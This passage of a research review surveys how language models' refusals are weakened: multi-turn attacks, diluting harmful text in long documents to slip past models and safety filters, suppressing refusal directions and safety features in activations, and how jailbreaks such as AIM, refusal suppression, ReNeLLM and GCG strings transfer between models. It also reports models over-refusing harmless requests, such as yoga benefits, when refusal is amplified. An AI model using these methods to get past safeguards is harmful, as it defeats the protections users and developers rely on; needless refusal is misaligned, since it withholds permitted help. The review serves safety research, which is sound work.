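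The success of a multi-turn attack seems to depend more on the content of particular exchanges than on their number. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time and generated the final response again. The attack then failed for 47.1% of the exchanges. If momentum simply built up with every answered message, removing one exchange should make little difference. Some of the attacks would have failed anyway, because a model can respond differently to the same conversation.

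Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined whether a multi-turn attack works only if the model wrote the earlier answers itself. They studied five conversations in which a user moved gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one, using Llama 3 8B and a version of it with extra protection. As the models were given more of the conversation, their internal activations for the same final answer looked more like those for harmless text. When the researchers presented the whole history, including the models' own answers, as a single user message, the activations were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. At least in these conversations, the models were responding to the accumulated text, regardless of who had supplied it, rather than staying consistent with their own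 earlier decisions.

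## What document length and dilution do to refusal

A long document can weaken refusal even within a single request. Fu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails, the 1,000 shortest, and 1,000 random ones. It refused the long documents less often on every task except correcting capitalization and writing the next sentence.

The three sets contained different texts, so length may not have caused the difference. A long answer to a harmful question may cover a different subject from a short one, or surround the harmful part with additional harmless explanation.

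When a document gets longer, the share of it that is harmful usually changes, and the relevance of the surrounding text to the request may change too. A 100-word threat sent by itself is entirely harmful. In a 5,000-word court record or cookbook, the same threat makes up 2% of the text, but the surrounding text helps explain it only in the court record. Later experiments have tried to separate the effects of length, harmful share and relevance.

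### Harmful instructions with long documents

Lu and colleagues built LongSafety from 1,543 test cases, each with an instruction and a document. The documents average 5,424 words. Paid annotators searched the web for texts on subjects such as fraud or gender bias. For each text, they wrote three instructions that might lead a model to answer unsafely, and the researchers kept the one most likely to do so.

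Many of these cases pair a harmless document with a harmful instruction. One pairs an academic article about the finances of the cocaine trade with a request for ways to take part in it. Another pairs a study of gender inequality among psychiatrists with a request to summarize the reasons for excluding women from research. LongSafety therefore mainly measures whether a document makes a model more likely to follow a harmful instruction, whereas the translation and summarization experiments measured how models handle harmful text from the user.

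Of the 16 models, only Anthropic's two Claude 3.5 models scored above 55%. The table gives the percentage of safe results for ten of the models.

| Model | Instruction alone | With the document, safe in both orders | Highest possible average for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 75.8 |
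| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 37.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6 | 12.3 | 56.2 |

The last column is needed because the scoring exaggerates the fall. The researchers ran every case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. The instruction alone had just one chance to produce an unsafe response. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of cases with a safe response in each order, and *s* the share that are safe in both. The share of cases with at least one safe response is *a* + *b* − *s*, which can't exceed 1, so

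$$\frac{a+b}{2}\;\le\;\frac{1+s}{2}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, *s* is 13.4%, so its average for a single order is at most 56.7%. That is still 17.5 percentage points below its score on the bare instruction, so adding the document did make this model less safe. For six of the 16 models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the scoring rule alone could account for the whole fall. A model's average reaches this upper limit only if no case was unsafe in both orders, which is unlikely, so the real falls are probably larger than the limit implies.

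Results also differed by task. With the document included, the models responded safely in 46.3% of question-answering cases on average, but in fewer than 30% of cases that asked them to generate text, brainstorm, summarize or rewrite. This fits the idea that safety training concentrates on questions. But each task had its own documents and instructions, so some of the gap may come from differences in how harmful the requests were.

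Some of the unsafe labels are also debatable. The models generally did badly on "sensitive topics" such as politics and religion, where every open model scored below 20%. One instruction in this category asks the model to rewrite an article to claim that all wars are just, which many people would consider a legitimate exercise in argument.

The models usually responded safely when the prompt included a safety reminder. A short reminder raised GPT-4o's score from 40.4% to 87.4% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 13.4% to 60.2%. A stronger prompt that told the models to put safety first raised the scores to 95.2% and 84.4%. These models can therefore still recognize a harmful request when the prompt contains a long document. Lu and colleagues did not report how many harmless requests the models would refuse with the same reminders.

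### Whether relevance or length matters more

To test whether a document's relevance matters, Lu and colleagues took 400 of the instructions and paired each with its original document, an unrelated document or random words, all of the same length. They also sent each instruction alone. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the original document. Unrelated documents and random words gave similar results. The choice of text made relatively little difference for the two Llama models.

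The researchers then varied document length, using 200 cases whose documents had more than 8,000 words. They divided each document into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each was to the subject, and built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and hardly changed as more text was added.

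Lu and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more than length for the two GPT models. The flat part of the curve supports this, since thousands of extra words made little difference once the most relevant paragraphs were included. The initial drop is harder to interpret. If they scored this test like the main one, adding any document also meant that two responses had to be safe, which would explain some of the drop.

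Length itself probably contributed to the decline for the Llama models. Relevance can't easily explain it, because each longer version added less relevant material than the one before.

Two of the published examples suggest that a relevant document can weaken refusal without supplying the answer. GPT-4o mini listed cyberattack methods that its document did not describe, and Llama 3.1 8B gave tips on writing fake news that were not in its document. Both models refused the same instructions without the documents. Lu and colleagues suggest that related text activates harmful knowledge the model already has. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't establish how often this happens.

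### The share of harmful text

Chu and colleagues tested document length and the proportion of harmful text separately on six models from 2023 and 2024. They shortened their 94 hateful texts to about 100 tokens each and asked the models to translate them.

The researchers varied length without changing the meaning by repeating the same text. This slightly reduced the rate of harmful translations for four of the models, which sometimes responded to the repetition itself, for instance by asking the user to stop repeating the text, but did not refuse more often. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose by up to 8 and 21 percentage points, respectively, when the input approached the researchers' maximum length.

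The share of harmful text had a larger effect. The researchers kept the input at about 1,000 tokens and replaced some of the copies with harmless passages. Reducing the hateful share from 100% to 10% raised the rate of harmful translations by 49 percentage points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated almost everything regardless of the mixture, and Vicuna's output was too unstable for a clear result.

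The inputs with a higher harmful share also contained more copies of the hateful text, so repetition could have caused the extra refusals. That is unlikely, because adding copies in the length test did not make the models refuse more. The harmless passages themselves seem to have made refusal less likely.

The variety of harmful material also affects refusal. Five different hateful texts led to fewer harmful translations than five copies of one text, with a difference of 30 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Real documents rarely repeat one passage, so a long document that is hateful throughout may be more likely to prompt a refusal than a short extract. This is another reason to doubt that length alone explains why Llama 2 processed the longest BeaverTails answers most often.

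A model can reasonably refuse less often when only a small share of a document is harmful, such as a news report that quotes one hateful post. In this experiment, however, the harmless passages were unrelated to the hateful text and did not justify including it.

The position of the hateful passage also affected the rate of harmful translations. With one hateful passage among five, Llama 3's rate peaked at 80% when the passage came third, and Llama 2's at 51% when it came fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo had their lowest rates when it came last. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna produced fewer harmful translations when it was in the middle, but only because they sometimes skipped it.

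### Whether models and filters notice the harmful part

A model might process a mostly harmless document because it fails to notice the harmful part. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well three small open models could find harmful sentences. They mixed harmful and harmless social media posts into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked the models for the numbers of the harmful ones.

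Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed made the models miss more harmful sentences and wrongly flag more harmless ones. Even so, the proportion of sentences they flagged stayed close to the true proportion of harmful ones. The models also found explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse.

A model needs to detect only one harmful sentence to refuse, so missing some should not prevent a refusal. The models' fairly accurate estimates suggest that they often detected harmful content. Detection failures may therefore explain only part of the fall in refusals when the harmful share is small. The effects of position on detection and translation also don't match well. Llama 3 was best at finding harmful sentences near the beginning and worst near the end, but in the translation test it was most likely to translate a hateful passage in the middle. This comparison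 is only suggestive because the inputs and tasks differed.

Safety filters have a simpler job than chat models because they classify text and don't have to carry out a task. They miss more harmful text when it is a small part of the input. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured this effect in 15 filters, counting different strictness settings of the same filter separately. They placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. For comparison, they also filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful text, increasing length without reducing the harmful share.

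| Input | Harmful texts flagged at 256 words | Harmful texts flagged at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Harmful text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell by 51 percentage points with filler and 18 with repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that dilution is the main cause, but the strength of that conclusion depends somewhat on the scale. Length accounts for about a third of the fall in percentage points but nearly half of the fall in log-odds, which is about 2.2 with filler and 1.0 with repetition. Dilution is the larger factor on both scales, but length also has a substantial effect.

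The filters' accuracy fell less on harmless inputs. The share they correctly passed dropped by only about one point on average, and most of the larger drops came from filters that stopped giving a readable verdict. Length also affected some filters much more than others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard still flagged 69% of the harmful texts at the greatest length, down from 84%, while a few filters flagged almost none.

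The researchers also tested why detection fell. In six filters, the model's attention to the harmful text when reaching its verdict fell by a factor of three to five as the filler grew. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input.) At the greater lengths, these filters flagged 48% of the harmful texts. Shortening the input helped only if the harmful text remained. The figure rose to 70% when the researchers hid the filler and left only the harmful text visible, but fell to 24% when they left an equal amount of filler visible instead.

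Related filler had opposite effects on filters and chat models. Filters detected about 2 to 4 points more when the filler was on the same subject as the harmful text than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the filter sensitive to the subject. A chat model may also be sensitive to the subject, but a related document makes the request look like ordinary work on a text, which could make refusal less likely. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

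### Newer models and very long inputs

Several recent models still refuse an openly harmful request placed inside a very long text. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 AdvBench requests word for word into long inputs, then asked the models a neutral question about the entire input. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

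| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the average decline. The other 14 models were safe 97% of the time at 64,000 tokens. The models were much less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim.

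These results look far better than LongSafety's, but improvements in the models can't be the only reason, because GPT-4o mini scored 97% here with 64,000 tokens and was safe in both orders in only 37% of LongSafety cases. AdvBench requests are more blatantly harmful than many of LongSafety's. The scoring was also more lenient, since a response counted as unsafe only if it received the top score for fulfilling the request, and partial help counted as safe.

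Adding meaningless text to a prompt can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful multi-step tasks using simulated tools, with up to 200,000 random tokens added after the instructions. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5 continued to refuse most of the tasks. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its original level according to the results section.

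These changes don't necessarily mean that safety training became stronger or weaker. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks had fallen from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's to zero. Grok's score on the harmful tasks also dropped sharply, so its lower refusal rate did not lead to more successful misuse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals.

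*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports that suspicion with questions that rest on a false assumption. A good answer would correct the assumption, but the models declined to answer more often as the input grew. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000. Researchers need to test harmless requests at the same length to tell whether a long input has made a model more cautious about harm or just less able to answer.

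## What happens inside the model when refusal is suppressed

The experiments so far mostly judge refusal by what models write. With an open model, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes while it reads a request, before it writes anything. These recordings can help show whether an attack makes the model represent a request as harmless, or whether it still represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse.

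### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through successive layers that each adjust it. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The most useful activations for studying refusal are at the end of the prompt, where a few formatting tokens close the user's message and open the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request, and its next token will begin an answer or a refusal.

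Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The refusal direction **r** runs from the average harmless point to the average harmful one:

$$\mathbf{r}\;=\;\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf{x}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here *H* is the set of harmful prompts, *B* is the set of harmless ones, and **x**(*t*) holds the activations for prompt *t* at one layer and one token position. The projection of a prompt measures how far its activations lie along that direction:

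$$p(t)\;=\;\frac{\mathbf{x}(t)\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖**r**‖ is the length of **r**.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the average harmless prompt at (2, 1) and the average harmful prompt at (5, 5). The refusal direction is then (3, 4), which has length 5. The average harmless prompt has a projection of (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2, and the average harmful prompt has a projection of 7. A new harmful request at (4, 5) has a projection of 6.4, so the model would probably refuse it. If an added instruction moves the request to (1, 1), the projection drops to 1.4, which is typical of a harmless prompt. A different instruction might move the request just as far, to (8, 2), but leave the projection at 6.4 because the movement is at right angles to the refusal direction.

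Many studies report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation vector. It is 1 when the activations point exactly along the refusal direction and 0 when they are at right angles to it. In the example, the move to (8, 2) lowers the cosine similarity from almost 1 to 0.78 even though the projection stays the same. A fall in cosine similarity can therefore mean either that the refusal signal shrank or that other activity grew.

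Arditi and colleagues tested the direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Suppressing the direction made them refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

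The direction therefore influences refusal, but what it represents is less clear. The two sets of prompts differed both in harmfulness and in whether the models refused them, so the difference between the averages mixes harm with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar interventions but does not treat them as proof that models ordinarily refuse this way.

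### What a ban on refusal does to the activations

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of attack on four open models, using 352 harmful prompts. The attacks included the 2023 refusal-suppression instruction and its inverted version. For each effective attack, the researchers calculated the average change it made to the activations at the end of the user's message. They then sent harmful requests without any attack and added this change directly to the activations. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

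| Condition | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression in the prompt | 84 | 72 | 47 | 32 |
| Inverted rules in the prompt | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No attack in the prompt, refusal suppression's average change added | 83 | 87 | 73 | 41 |
| No attack in the prompt, random change added | 3 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The top two rows repeat the 2023 comparison on eleven times as many prompts, and the gap is now far too large to be due to chance. The other rows show that the internal change can suppress refusal even when the prompt contains no rules about wording. The researchers rescaled the changes to a common length, so these figures do not measure how strongly the instruction itself affects the model.

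Subtracting the same change had the opposite effect. Ball and colleagues took successful prompts from many kinds of attack and subtracted the average change caused by refusal suppression. The success rate fell from 100% to below 1% on three models and to 5% on MPT. A random change only lowered it to between 57% and 71%. Refusal suppression thus seems to share part of its mechanism with role play and even with nonsense strings optimized by a program.

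Some of that overlap may have little to do with refusal. Translating a request into Italian rarely works as an attack on Vicuna 13B. Yet subtracting the change that translation causes still reduced the success rate of other attacks to about 36%, compared with 66% for subtracting the random change. Undoing almost any alteration to a plain harmful request may make the model more likely to refuse.

Ball and colleagues also measured what they call harmfulness, the difference between the activations for harmful questions and for harmless rewrites of them. Most of the effective attacks lowered it at the end of the user's message, though much less on MPT than on the other models. This measure is built almost exactly like the refusal direction and taken at the same place, so the drop could reflect weaker refusal as easily as weaker recognition of harm. The drop was smaller on every model except MPT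 when the researchers averaged over all the message's tokens.

The size of the drop did not predict how often an attack succeeded. One role-play attack succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen with a fairly small drop. An attack that hid the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 30% to 63% of prompts, depending on the model.

Attacks that use optimized strings have a similar effect on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues added one such string to 128 harmful instructions for a small Qwen model, and the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless instructions. Random strings of the same length barely changed it. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string. The experiment tested only one string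 on one model, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked decline in similarity under jailbreak prompts.

### One direction or several

If a single direction controlled refusal, suppressing it should work about as well as suppressing several. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. They mapped the activations for 4,000 harmful prompts into 16 regions, calculated a direction for each region, and searched for the most effective combination of two to seven directions. The table gives attack success rates on 159 harmful requests for five of the models.

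| Model | No intervention | One direction suppressed | Several suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 93.7% |

One direction was nearly enough to suppress refusal in the Qwen models but not in the others. The comparison somewhat favours larger sets of directions, because the researchers searched many combinations and reported the best number for each model. That advantage is unlikely to explain the 59-point gap on Llama 2. Success on that model rose from 7.5% with two directions to 45.9% with four.

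The 0% result for Llama 2 is less certain. Arditi and colleagues had obtained 22.6% with a single direction on the same benchmark, but Piras and colleagues could not reproduce this. Arditi and colleagues' result rose to 79.9% without Llama 2's standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. That is higher than the result for several directions with the prompt in place. The case for using several directions on Llama 2 therefore depends partly on the system prompt, although Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also show large gaps between one direction and several.

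The directions that Piras and colleagues found are mostly similar, so they probably do not represent separate reasons for refusing. The researchers suggest that refusal occupies a curved region of the activation space, which a single straight line only approximates.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested how well a single direction in a model's activations predicts whether the model refuses or complies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a direction calculated from average differences at one layer scored 0.65. A classifier using all the activations at that layer scored about 0.85. Pushing the activations along the single direction during a strong attack restored no refusals.

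### Safety features that jailbreaks suppress

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for smaller components by using a second network to break each model's computation into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable subject. One feature responded to requests for classified, medical or other confidential information. In each of five models, they picked 50 features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, then switched them off one at a time.

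For between 78% and 100% of these features, switching the feature off turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. Switching off the most influential feature, in Gemma 3 4B, did so for 82.5% of the refused prompts the researchers tested it on.

Swain and Dutta next had another model rewrite refused requests, for instance as fiction or educational material, until the target model answered. They tracked ten features in each of three chat models. Twenty of the 30 features became less active, by as much as 80%, and other active features inhibited nearly all of those 20 more strongly. However, the Gemma feature that had mattered most for refusal became 16% more active. An attack can therefore succeed without suppressing a feature that refusal depends on heavily.

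To test whether inhibition alone could cause compliance, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and multiplied the activity of the inhibiting features by eight. The safety features' activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals became harmful answers, compared with 5% when the researchers amplified random features from the same layers. Restoring one suppressed feature after a successful attack rarely made the model refuse again, presumably because the attack had affected several at once.

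These jailbreaks all reframed the request rather than simply banning refusal phrases. A ban might suppress the same features, or it might leave them active and take effect later, when the model generates words.

### How early a refusal can be predicted

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 10,000 prompts to distinguish those a model should refuse from those it should answer. In three models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters, the best probes from the first half of the layers were right more than 99% of the time. Attackers can use such probes to search for jailbreaks faster, because they no longer have to run the whole model on every candidate.

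The probes' accuracy probably overstates how early the model settles on a refusal. The labels appear to come from the prompts' source datasets rather than from each model's behavior, so a probe that detected only harmful subject matter would score just as well. This may be why the probes did so much better than the classifier in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which had to distinguish actual refusals from compliance. Also, one of the three models was Qwen3Guard, which is designed to detect unsafe text.

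Another reason for caution is that a reasoning model's refusal can depend on a chain of thought it has not yet written when the probe reads the prompt. Collu and colleagues themselves caution that a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the signal for harm at two places in the prompt. They build on Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent harmfulness mainly at the tokens of the request and refusal mainly at the tokens after it. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both inside a role-play scenario. They scored how much of the original difference in activations between the two requests remained, from 0 (none) to 1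 (all).

In three models, when role play overturned a refusal, the later layers scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens where the reply begins. When the model refused despite the role play, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but little of that distinction remained just before they responded.

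Putting the missing difference back at the start of the reply restored refusal, and did so in every case with the best settings. The researchers chose those settings on the same requests they tested on, so that result is optimistic. Later interventions, tested on separate requests, also made models refuse harmless prompts. One increased such refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so these signals do not cleanly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

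One part of the role-play prompts resembles refusal suppression because it states the task and rules for the output. Adding this part to the fictional scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 53.7 percentage points. Reversing its average effect on the activations lowered the rate by 11 to 35 points, depending on the model. Rules about the output can therefore weaken refusal by changing the activations before the model writes the first word of its reply.

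Other attacks affect the model's internal signals differently. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately and found that a well-known role-play prompt lowered only the refusal signal, while an attack that disguises the request as code lowered both. Automated rewriting lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and it still produced successful jailbreaks. Evidently, an attack can work without a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt. With role play and rewriting, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its answer, but too late to stop the answer.

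### Routine tasks and the missing measurement

None of these studies measured the refusal direction while a model summarized or translated a harmful document. The closest test used multiple-choice questions, which resemble those tasks because the user supplies the text and asks for a narrow operation on it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked each of 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity twice, once with four options and an instruction to give only the letter, and once as an open question.

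Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused multiple-choice versions of questions that it usually refused in open form. For those questions, cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern only weakly.

The instruction about the answer format caused most of the change in Llama's behaviour. When the researchers added it to a prompt that already contained the options, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal fell from about 50% to about 5%. That is a shift of about 2.9 in log-odds, close to the shift of 3 in the earlier hypothetical example of a ban on refusal phrases. A sentence that only described the question as multiple choice had much less effect.

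An instruction to write a single letter rules out starting with a refusal, so the drop in the probability of a refusal's first token might only show that the model follows instructions. The lower similarity to the refusal direction is better evidence that refusal itself weakened. But the two versions in that comparison also differed in their options and system prompts, so the format instruction may not be the only cause.

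Choosing a letter also reveals far less than translating a document, so the result may not apply to translation. For translation, the two main explanations predict different activations. If safety training never linked translation to refusal, the signal for harm should be strong across the document and weak where the reply begins, as it was with role play. If a long and mostly harmless document hides the harmful passage, the signal should already be weak while the model reads that passage.

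Chu and colleagues' results for short hateful texts favour the first explanation, since most of the models they tested rarely translated such texts when told to check them first. But the instruction to check may have produced a signal that an ordinary translation request would not.

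## How far refusal suppression carries over between models

An attack transfers when text developed on one model, the source, also works on another, the target. Transfer lets someone with an open model's weights prepare an attack on a closed model that they can reach only through a chat window. If the same text suppresses refusal in models from several companies, those companies probably share a flaw in how they teach refusal, and fixing one model's training data will not remove it from the others.

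### The same written prompt on several models

A refusal-suppressing instruction in plain English needs no source model, so researchers can test the same wording on several models, but its success can vary widely between them. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested AIM, a role-play prompt that ranked near the top of a jailbreak-sharing website that April. On their 32 requests, it succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but never with Claude v1.3. On 317 additional requests, it succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4 and again never with Claude. The success rate of refusal suppression by itself varied less, from 16% to 28% across the three models.

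Claude also refused a harmless control question inside a role-play prompt, so its resistance to role play does not seem to have come from judging each request. Refusing every prompt with rules about wording would block more legitimate requests than refusing all role play, because ordinary users set such rules all the time.

Eight of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tried on both models succeeded on at least half of the 32 requests with GPT-4. Only three of these also worked well on Claude, and all three combined refusal suppression with Base64 and other techniques. The other five, including AIM, succeeded on at most 9% of requests with Claude. The three combinations may have carried over because of Base64 rather than refusal suppression, since Base64 alone worked about equally well on both models.

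The effect of refusal suppression varied more in later tests on open models. Guo and colleagues, for example, found that it lowered the share of safe responses on Sorry-Bench by 45 percentage points for Gemma-2-27B but only 3 for Gemma-2-9B. Both models come from the same company and generation, so a result for one model may not hold even for a closely related one.

### Comparisons across many attacks

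Li and colleagues compared 56 techniques and found that the three most effective groups were role play, machine-optimized strings, and a group of inserted instructions that includes refusal suppression and dictated openings. The paper shows individual techniques' success rates in charts, so refusal suppression's high rank is clearer than its exact rate.

Some of the oldest jailbreak prompts still work. The AIM prompt succeeded every time on four open models from 2025 (Gemma-3-27B, Ministral-3-14B, Seed-OSS-36B and openPangu-7B), even though it had been public for about two years and the developers could have trained their models against it. Other weaknesses were specific to one model. Base64 attacks raised the success rate more than fourfold on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B, which otherwise ranked among the three safest of the 32 models in the study.

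A model's size and age also predicted its resistance poorly. Li and colleagues ranked all 32 models by their worst results across several attacks. Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, ranked above three models that came out a year or more later, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable. Further training can weaken a model's resistance. After DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% when the prompt ended with a passage imitating a helpful train of thought.

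*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models. None is refusal suppression as such. The closest is LLM-Adaptive, which searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a word of agreement. ReNeLLM resembles the other attack in this report because it presents the harmful request as part of a routine task such as writing code.

The researchers measured how evenly each attack worked with a concentration index. For each of *N* models, they divided the attack's success rate on that model by the sum of its rates on all the models. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the resulting share for model *i*, the index is

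$$C\;=\;s_1^2+s_2^2+\cdots+s_N^2$$

An attack that works equally well on *k* models and never on the rest has an index of 1/*k*, so the lowest possible value with ten models is 0.10. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of requests with six models and on no more than 5% with the other four, and its index is 0.16, or about one sixth. Across the three models from 2023, the index is 0.51 for AIM and 0.35 for refusal suppression. AIM therefore worked on the equivalent of two models and refusal suppression on nearly all three, though it succeeded much less often.

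These figures come from attacking each model directly. To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues built prompts on four source models and tried them on three others: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The transfer ratio in the last column is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source.

| Attack | Average success, ten models | Concentration index | Average success after transfer | Average transfer ratio |
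|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (routine task) | 67% | 0.12 | 32% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 61% | 0.11 | 31% | 0.62 |
| LLM-Adaptive (agreeing opening) | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 49% | 0.12 | 36% | 0.90 |
| CipherChat (cipher) | 27% | 0.16 | 4% | 0.14 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 26% | 0.15 | 11% | 2.62 |

No attack transferred more than 43% of the time on average. DrAttack has the highest ratio of target to source success rates only because it rarely worked on some of the sources. It succeeded on 2.5% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the source, so an 11% success rate on a target would give a ratio of more than 4. A high ratio can therefore reflect a source that was hard to attack rather than prompts that transfer well.

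ReNeLLM's results also show that a model's average attack success rate can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest averages across the 13 attacks, at 23% and 17%, but ReNeLLM succeeded on 80% and 69% of requests with them. It never succeeded with Qwen2.5-Max, which had a higher average. A model that resists attacks that argue with or pressure it can evidently still comply with a harmful request presented as ordinary work.

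The newest models in these two comparisons date from 2025, so the comparisons do not show how well a ban on refusal phrases works on models released in 2026. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and other recent closed models, but with user-written openings instead of the 56 techniques.

### Three success rates for machine-optimized strings

GCG, the best-known program for finding strings that suppress refusal, makes small changes to a string placed after a harmful request. It keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, usually one that agrees to help. DSN, the attack in *Don't Say No*, searches for strings that both make such an opening more likely and make refusals less likely. Xu and colleagues survey DSN but do not test it.

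Researchers have disagreed about whether such strings work on models and requests other than those used to find them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) argues that they do not work universally. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites that paper as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion, partly because it calculates success differently.

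They made one string for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every string on every request. Let *J*(*q<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*) be 1 if string *x<sub>j</sub>* produces a harmful response to request *q<sub>i</sub>*, and 0 otherwise. With *N* requests and *N* strings, the three rates are

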